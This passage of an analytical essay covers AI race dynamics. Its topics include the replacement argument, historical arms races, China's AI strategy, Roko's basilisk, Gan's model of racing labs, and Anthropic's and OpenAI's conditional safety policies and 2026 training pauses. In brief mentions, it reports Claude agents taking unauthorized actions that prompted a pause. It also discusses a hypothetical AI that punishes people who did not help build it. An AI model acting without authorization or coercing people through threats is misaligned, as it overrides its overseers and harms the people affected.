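Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend a "principle of conformity", under which a person in this situation should be less willing to act alone than their own estimate suggests. That person could apply it by talking to the others, following the majority view, or allowing for the fact that the person keenest to act is usually mistaken. A majority vote works well in the example, but giving everyone a veto also blocks most good projects.

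AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably correlated. This makes it less likely that a single outlier goes ahead, but more likely that all the companies are wrong together.

The replacement argument makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose four of five companies correctly think the AI would be harmful, and the fifth starts building it. The other four now have good evidence that someone will build it regardless. If they think they are more careful than the fifth, they may all start building it too, so one company's mistake can start a race.

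### Judging one's own merits

People who start a company to keep AI away from somebody worse have to compare themselves with that person. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

Two years later, some of OpenAI's founders worried that it might become what they were trying to prevent. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message that Ilya Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017 on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. All four feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so Sutskever and Brockman thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also told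 Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement.

Even an accurate judgement may go out of date. A draft of OpenAI's first announcement described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", but by 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2015 it may have been reasonable to argue that OpenAI would do better than Google because it didn't need to make money, but that argument needs rechecking once OpenAI does need to make money.

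Critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and other models as advances on that frontier. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares of its own. This gives Amodei a strong motive to believe that the world is better off with Anthropic in front, though it doesn't make him insincere.

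### Rivals who were further behind than they seemed

In 1939 physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, hated the idea of such a weapon but decided to work on one because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using his. He moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, early in 1944.

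By then the German project was no longer a serious competitor. The German army had given up control of it in 1942 after concluding that it wouldn't produce a weapon in time for the war. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made. Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned the bomb, asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist who left it on grounds of conscience.

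Rotblat explained his decision in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) and considered why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The argument that had brought many of them to Los Alamos no longer applied, but by then they had other reasons to continue.

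The missile gap was a mistake about how fast a rival was building. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, a new estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true figure was probably lower. America was ahead, but went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than America.

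People also underestimate their rivals. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by the middle of 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Musk wrote in 2016 that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is often sensible for a single company, since being overtaken is worse than working too hard. But if every competitor follows this advice, each will think its rivals are moving faster than they are, and they will all speed up.

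### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described it as his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Chinese developers also stay close to the American frontier, partly through distillation, and the state is trying hard to make its own advanced chips.

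These facts fit a race to superintelligence, but they also fit a strategy of following closely and selling useful products, which Astral Codex Ten calls "fast follow". By its account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models will trail by a year or two in the meantime. China hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots, drones and weapons sooner than America does. A government that expected superintelligence soon would worry much more about a gap of one or two years, because the leader might get there first.

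China's published plans also suggest that it is not racing to build AGI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrates on adoption, and aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was pursuing an AGI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite him, add that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers release many strong models for anyone to download, both of which a country in an all-out race would probably stop.

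The 2026 evidence is less direct. The assessments by Rendall and colleagues and by Brookings, mentioned earlier, point away from a race to superintelligence. But when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the response from China was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Someone who thinks China is racing could take this as a refusal to slow down. It could equally be the reaction of a country that is behind and suspects the leader of trying to keep it behind. Amodei's plan does include maintaining restrictions on chip exports.

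The evidence best fits a China with ambitious companies and a government that cares more about AI adoption than about superintelligence. This could change quickly, and a secret state programme would leave less public evidence. But the replacement argument can hold even if China isn't racing. It requires that a Chinese project would build the AI reasonably soon if America held back, even with fewer new American models to copy.

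If Amodei is right about Chinese chips, America can take some care without being overtaken. In a January essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he said China was several years behind America in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. He used this to argue against selling chips to China.

How much care the leader can take depends on the size of its lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on safety. The central estimate from the earlier comparison of models is a lead of seven months, and six months of safety work would use up nearly all of that. Modest safety laws would use up much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they would add one or two percent to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about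 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, that reduction would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

Supporters of the national version also have to show that a Chinese lead would be worse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. People have strong reasons to prefer that a democracy hold great power over others, but those reasons don't show that an American company would be less likely than a Chinese one to lose control of its AI.

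### When the argument succeeds

The replacement argument works best when a particular rival is close to finishing, would clearly do worse and would not react to a newcomer. George's colleague knew who would get the job and how that person would behave. Rotblat's reasoning in 1939 was also fairly strong, because he had a specific enemy in mind and there was no prospect of an agreement with Hitler. It became weak once Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he left the Manhattan Project when he learned this.

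Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that conditions in AI are close enough for the argument to work. Several companies were already building large models when Anthropic started, and they would have continued without it. The defenders also have three answers to the charge that Anthropic speeds up the race.

Their most direct answer is that a company can limit how much it speeds up its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This restraint was easier for a small company than it is for the current leader. Amodei now accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

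He also argues that a careful company makes its rivals more careful. He calls this a "Race to the Top", which is different from a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this effect is as strong as he believes, a newcomer could raise its rivals' safety instead of lowering it, and the earlier calculation would come out in its favour. But he is describing his own company's influence, and nobody can observe how the others would have behaved without it.

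Amodei's answer to the national version of this argument is export controls. A country can lengthen its lead by going faster or by holding its rival back, but going faster leaves less time for care. He told ChinaTalk that America would probably need some of both. China may also conclude from the controls that it is in a race, which could create part of the danger they are meant to reduce.

Anyone who sincerely makes the replacement argument should welcome a rule that limits every competitor at once, because abstaining would then no longer leave a worse builder to go ahead. Altman promised in 2015 to support all regulation, and Amodei now proposes laws to slow the leading companies, though not by so much that China overtakes America. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar condition about rival companies. It commits Anthropic to follow stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be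 confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. How often that commitment applies will depend on how well the companies can check on one another.

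## Do threats and promises attributed to a future AI survive not knowing which AI will be built?

Some people argue that we have a personal reason to help build an AI, because it might reward those who helped create it or punish those who could have helped and didn't. Like the hopes for project A, these promises and threats depend on which AI is built.

### Roko's argument

The best-known example appeared on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. A user called Roko posted about people who gave money to reduce existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. Yudkowsky deleted the post, but two later articles, LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* and RationalWiki's more mocking one of the same name, quote its central passage.

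Roko supposed that everything had gone well, and that a superintelligence with no serious rivals (a singleton) was acting on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). About 150,000 people die every day, and this AI could have saved many of them if it had existed sooner, as it might have if people had given more money. The AI can't change the past, but people in 2010 might have given more if they had foreseen a punishment for giving too little. Roko therefore thought that the AI "may have precommitted to punish" anyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income. People who had thought about this possibility would be the most likely targets, since only they could have foreseen the threat.

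An example on LessWrong uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to show how a threat could work backwards in time. Alice lives first and has somehow read the program that Bob will run. She sees that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave him the money before he exists. Bob influences her only through her accurate knowledge of his program.

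Roko meant the post as an objection to CEV, which he wanted to replace with a design that couldn't use threats against people trying to reduce the risks. Some readers instead took the post for an advertisement for Yudkowsky's institute. Other users named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

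### One design with one policy

The argument works only if one particular AI comes first and has one particular policy towards people in its past. Roko's passage begins with "if a positive singularity does occur", so it doesn't predict that one will. To treat it as a reason to give money, a donor has to multiply the chance that an AI following CEV comes first by the chance that such an AI would punish ungenerous donors, and also consider what other AIs might do if they came first instead.

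RationalWiki's example of another AI is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream". AM blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills almost everyone and torments the five survivors. Anyone who expected an AI like AM would do better to obstruct AI development than to fund it.

A rival with the opposite policy could also be much more ordinary. Project C, the government laboratory, might finish first, and its government might order the system to punish everyone who funded foreign competitors. Project A's most generous donors would then be in the most trouble. A group of cautious governments might also finish first after a long pause, and their AI might reward the people who had slowed everyone down.

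### The many-gods objection

Critics of a much older argument made the same point. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose only something finite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so believing has the higher expected value however unlikely God's existence is.

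Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* traces how later philosophers developed this reply, now called the many-gods objection. Mackie pointed out that the church with the key to salvation might be that of the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. Cargile showed how easily anyone can invent more candidates, since for every real number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number best. Martin imagined a "perverse master", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, who punishes people who bet on him and rewards those who don't.

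According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky observed in the original discussion that people could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's, and in 2020 Roko agreed that the many-gods objection applies to his argument.

In the simplest version of the objection, AI X punishes people who held back, AI Y punishes people who helped, and each punishment has a value of −1,000.

| | X comes first | Y comes first |
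|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | −1,000 | 0 |

If X and Y each have a 1 percent chance of coming first, helping and holding back both have an expected value of −10, so the two threats cancel. That leaves only the ordinary advantages and disadvantages of helping. If helping takes 2 units of money and effort and has no other benefit, it is worse than holding back by 2 units.

If X's chance is 1.5 percent and Y's is still 1 percent, holding back is worth −15 and helping is worth −12, including its cost. The threats no longer cancel, and helping is better by 3. In general, if X has probability p, Y has probability q, the punishment is S and helping costs c, then helping is better when

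p − q > c/S

The right-hand side shrinks as the punishment grows. If the punishment is 100 times worse, X needs to be only 0.002 percentage points more likely than Y. Someone can therefore base a very strong conclusion on a tiny difference in probability by making the threat terrible enough.

Duncan derives almost the same condition for religion in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. He compares a god who saves only Christians with one who saves only non-believers, and gives salvation an arbitrarily large finite value. The gains and losses of this life then hardly matter, and the better bet is the god more likely to exist.

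He has a good reason for avoiding infinity. For example, an urn might hold a million marbles, only one of them white. One lottery ticket wins unless the white marble is drawn, and another wins only if it is. If the prize has infinite value, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet everyone would choose the first. (*Surreal Decisions* (2021) keeps the prizes infinite but uses a richer system of numbers to analyse a wager with several gods.) So a critic who says that an opposing god or AI is possible must also show that it is about as likely as the original, or that nobody can tell which is likelier.

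### Are some candidates likelier than others?

Defenders of Pascal's wager reply that some gods are much more likely than others. Schlesinger recommends betting on the most probable god when several offer an infinite reward. Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals, and so more probable. Franklin adds that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians around 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka answers that those Parisians also knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism.

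An AI that followed CEV was never the only one that somebody might build, although a defender of Roko's argument could say that in 2010 CEV may have been the only plan for a good superintelligence that many LessWrong readers took seriously.

The defender has a better argument that X is more likely than Y. An AI that punishes people for holding back gives them a reason to build it, while an AI like AM gives them a reason not to, so X should be more likely to exist if people respond to such threats at all. This is a fair reply to the perverse master objection, but it doesn't deal with rival projects, because C's system would have as much reason to threaten A's donors as A's system would have to threaten C's.

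Suppose that A, B and C have 20, 30 and 50 percent chances of finishing first, as in the earlier example, and that each system, if built, has a 1 percent chance of punishing everyone who didn't support its project. A person who supports nobody then has a 1 percent risk of punishment. The risk is 0.8 percent for A's donors, 0.7 percent for B's and 0.5 percent for C's. Anyone who takes the threat seriously therefore has a reason to support the project most likely to win, even if its win would be worst for the world, so the threat was a weak reason to give money to a small charity in 2010.

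With these numbers, supporting any project is still safer than supporting none. Duncan reaches the same result when the only gods are one who saves Christians and one who saves Muslims, since a non-believer loses either way. He then adds a god who saves only non-believers. The equivalent here is a winning AI that punishes everybody who helped speed up the race. If there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the winner would have this policy instead, A's donors are worse off than people who gave nothing.

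Nobody can tell whether that chance is 0.1 percent or 0.3 percent. Test scores and chip counts are evidence about which project is ahead, but they don't show how its future system would treat people who had held back years before. That would depend on the system's final design, how its training turned out and perhaps its owners' orders. So even a very good forecast of the winner gives the donor only one of the two probabilities they need.

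Duncan reaches a similar conclusion about gods. He thinks scripture is weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. He also thinks a god who rewarded people for refusing to believe without enough evidence would be somewhat less unjust, and so a little more plausible as a perfect being. He doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.001 percent. A believer may reasonably think he underrates scripture, but for a future AI there isn't even a disputed scripture describing its policy.

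This ignorance doesn't prove that p and q are equal. If each could be anywhere between 0.01 and 1 percent, they could differ by almost a full percentage point in either direction, and a huge punishment would make the expected value of helping either very high or very negative. A donor who doesn't know whether p or q is larger can't use the threat to decide and has to rely on ordinary grounds, such as what the money would achieve.

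The many-gods objection also works only if the candidate AIs want incompatible things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If every likely AI would reward the same behaviour, their promises would add up instead of cancelling. Roko wrote about reducing existential risk in general. Many AIs might approve of that, but they could disagree about who had reduced it. For example, an AI judging the donors to Yudkowsky's institute would have to decide whether their money had made AI safer or mainly sped up the race.

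Uncertainty about which project will win doesn't make every promise of a reward worthless. A person who buys shares in project B receives a legal claim on its profits, and can value that claim according to B's chance of success. The shareholder knows who made the promise, what it covers and which court will enforce it, while a donor who hopes for a future AI's gratitude knows none of these things.

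### Would the AI carry out the threat?

There is a separate objection to the threats even if everyone knows which AI will be built. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources and couldn't make it arrive any earlier. According to causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, the AI would have no reason to punish anyone.

Yudkowsky had proposed a different account, timeless decision theory, in which two agents who know each other's reasoning well enough can cooperate without any contact. If that is possible, a threat across time might be too. But in 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. The AI would also prefer to have people believe the threat and then not carry it out, and it would gain nothing by threatening people who refuse to give in to threats.

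Not knowing which AI will come first weakens the mechanism further. Alice had read Bob's program, but a donor in 2010 didn't know which of many possible programs would run, let alone what was in it. No particular AI could therefore assume that the donor had foreseen its policy.

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Many outsiders concluded that he and the forum's users believed the argument. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake" and said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit in spreading it. In a 2016 survey of about 1,600 current and former LessWrong readers, 79 percent said the basilisk had never made them anxious, 9 percent said it had, and 12 percent said it had but that they worried about everything. Respondents chose whether to take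 part, so the figures are only a rough guide. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still describes the thought experiment as popular among people in the technology industry.

Yudkowsky thought there was about a zero probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping. If he ever expected a design to do this, he wrote, "I would just build a different AI instead". This is a good answer to Roko, because Roko's scenario assumed that the careful project would win. If another project wins, Yudkowsky won't choose the AI's policy, and if the winner can't control its system, the winner won't choose it either.

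## What happens if one developer slows down?

A developer that thinks AI is moving too fast can slow down or add safeguards even if its rivals don't, which is called unilateral restraint. The alternative is a common rule that limits every competitor at once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses a model of racing AI labs to estimate how much each approach would achieve.

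### Why labs race faster than they would together choose

Each lab in the model divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI stronger. Safety research always gets 5 percent. The lab chooses how much goes to capability research, and customers get the rest. Gan's takeoff period runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each lab spends half its computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

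Cutting research delays the finish less than one might expect. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that a lab needs four times as much to move twice as fast. A lab that halves its research share still finishes after 22 months, because it has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger rises as models get stronger, and training each new model adds some more. A year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the danger at every later stage. A slower lab therefore reaches each stage with more safety research done, but it also spends longer there. In Gan's main example, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the risk from the extra time.

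A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth as much as everything else the labs own. Being ahead helps a lab win but doesn't guarantee it. If three labs are level, each has a 33 percent chance of winning, and a lab that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance.

Suppose one of three level labs considers finishing a month later. The wait costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because it gets its money later, and another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. In return the risk falls, but only the third of it that comes from this lab's own research. The month is worth it only if the same delay by all three labs would reduce the total risk by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. In general, a racing lab accepts another month of delay if

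V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) when every lab takes a month longer. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

If a common rule delays all the labs equally, nobody's odds of winning change, and the industry gets the whole reduction in risk. Another month of delay is then worth it whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent, whereas the threshold for racing labs is 33 times as high.

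| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

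The common rule nearly stops capability research. The labs still finish within six years because their computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in that time. Gan assumes that computing power would keep growing this way even though the labs were using hardly any of it for research.

Two forces make racing labs go faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is the shared hazard, because each lab ignores the harm its research might do to its rivals. If a lottery decided the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm its research might do, it would fall to 33 percent. Each force amplifies the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the added risk between them. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule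 when its share is averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed.

Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would slow down to the pace set by the common rule even if there were no such rule. In practice, open releases come late and leave some research private. Foreign rivals can also use these releases, which the model doesn't account for.

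The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model's results follow from these two choices, so they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is or how strong the contest really is.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less than half the gap. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the labs would use more than half their computing power for capability research even without a contest, which is inconsistent with the model's starting point.

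### What one lab achieves alone

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The most extreme restraint achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would, and most of that effect comes from the restrained lab's own research. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

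When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for care, but the race between the rivals also becomes closer, which is a reason to hurry. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times a lab's other business, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

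By Gan's formulas, a lab that cut its research to 0.06 percent would finish about four years after its rivals. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. Each rival's expected payoff would roughly double. Under the common rule, every lab's payoff would more than triple, but each could still gain by secretly speeding up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gan concludes that labs wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow the common pace.

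These payoffs cover only what happens to the labs. For everyone else, a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent would be an enormous benefit, even if a common rule could reduce it much further. The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the race. A lab that does less research has more computing power to sell, so restraint may cost it less than the model implies. Each lab also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, which rules out the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, where firms slow down because they can watch and punish each other.

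### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a promise of unilateral restraint that it loosened in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

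Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that the company instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new framework is not binding, and Anthropic says it will change over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

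A company that is clearly behind has little effect on the pace of the race, so asking only the leader to delay makes some sense. But leads are short, and companies keep their best models private. Two closely matched companies could each believe the other was ahead, so neither would have to delay. Anthropic was first in public rankings in late November, but its own leaders also judge whether the risk is significant.

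Other companies have made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some precautions only if others did.

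Conditions like these can raise or lower safety efforts across an industry. Suppose three companies score 8, 6 and 3 for their safety efforts. If each promises to match the best of the others, they all end up at 8. If each promises only to stay slightly ahead of the least careful, the first two could drop to just above 3. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors works like the first rule if it means the most careful competitor, and OpenAI's clause permits something closer to the second.

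People still argue about whether the older policies promised that a developer would pause even if its rivals didn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum discussion, quotes an earlier article in which developers were to delay AI "if needed" until their safeguards were ready. One participant thinks it would be strange to read this as applying only when other developers delay too. But the same article warned that patchy enforcement could leave responsible developers at a disadvantage, which is similar to the reason Anthropic later gave for changing its policy.

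### Delays in practice

Amodei says in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 for about six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and delayed the race by at most a few months.

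Both companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 21 August its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company studied "various degrees of misalignment", as its head, Sam Altman, described them to Heath (*Will Anthropic slow down?*, 2026). OpenAI's extra monitoring also increased the computing power used by the monitored work by about 20 percent.

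*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. By September it had resumed most of this training, but it kept some of the riskiest environments off while staff reviewed them or improved the monitoring. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. A visible failure can evidently make a company pause during a race without waiting for a common rule, but both pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work.

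The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff to that work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects are continuing, that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

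In Gan's main example, a lab that slowed down enough to finish six weeks later would reduce its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 74 percent, or to 72 percent if all three labs did the same. A short delay by one lab therefore only slightly lowers its chance of winning, but it also does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe unless the lab uses the time unusually well or persuades others to follow.

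Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. The company had told investors in October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. Its shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, but it doesn't show that they liked it, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that same day, which forces some funds to buy.

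The announcement came less than four weeks after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. At that speed, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would lose only as much progress as it used to make in about 11 weeks. The acceleration had gained it about 47 weeks of progress at the old pace in a year.

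Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the information that had best informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His concern about rivals is fair, but the secrecy also makes it harder for them to trust that Anthropic is holding back.

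Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop stronger ones. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This estimate comes from one model of takeoff, but it suggests a company can follow such a rule and still move almost as fast as before.

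### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic rests partly on how much its own restraint slows things down and partly on a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices once recruits start citing them. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate these pressures because nobody coordinates them.

Safety policies are probably the best evidence for this. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and says that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Competition was only part of the cause, since a group of companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Kaplan told TIME (2025) that competitors who saw Anthropic doing this well would "feel more incentivized to copy us". If he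 was right, competitors may also copy the weaker promises that Anthropic adopted the following February.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, objects that Anthropic builds ever stronger models to have influence, and that this pushes its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company in second place can still lead on safety. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is stronger for a company in front.

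Mowshowitz likes the hiring example but worries that candidates who want to work at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in. Other companies would then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. This could still lead to better practices, at least until the companies noticed the mistake.

A developer can also copy only the visible part of another's practice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes both promises but says neither company has fully kept its own, because each has intellectual property to protect.

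Gan's model partly supports both men. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. This is slightly better than the 57 percent that one lab could achieve by almost giving up capability research, so a company that really could persuade all its rivals to do more safety work might achieve more than one that dropped out. But the labs would respond to the extra safety by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they did the same amount of safety research and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

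### If America slowed down alone

A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. If all the American companies slowed down, their order would stay the same, and the main worry would be that China might catch up. Many people assume that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed until they took the lead.

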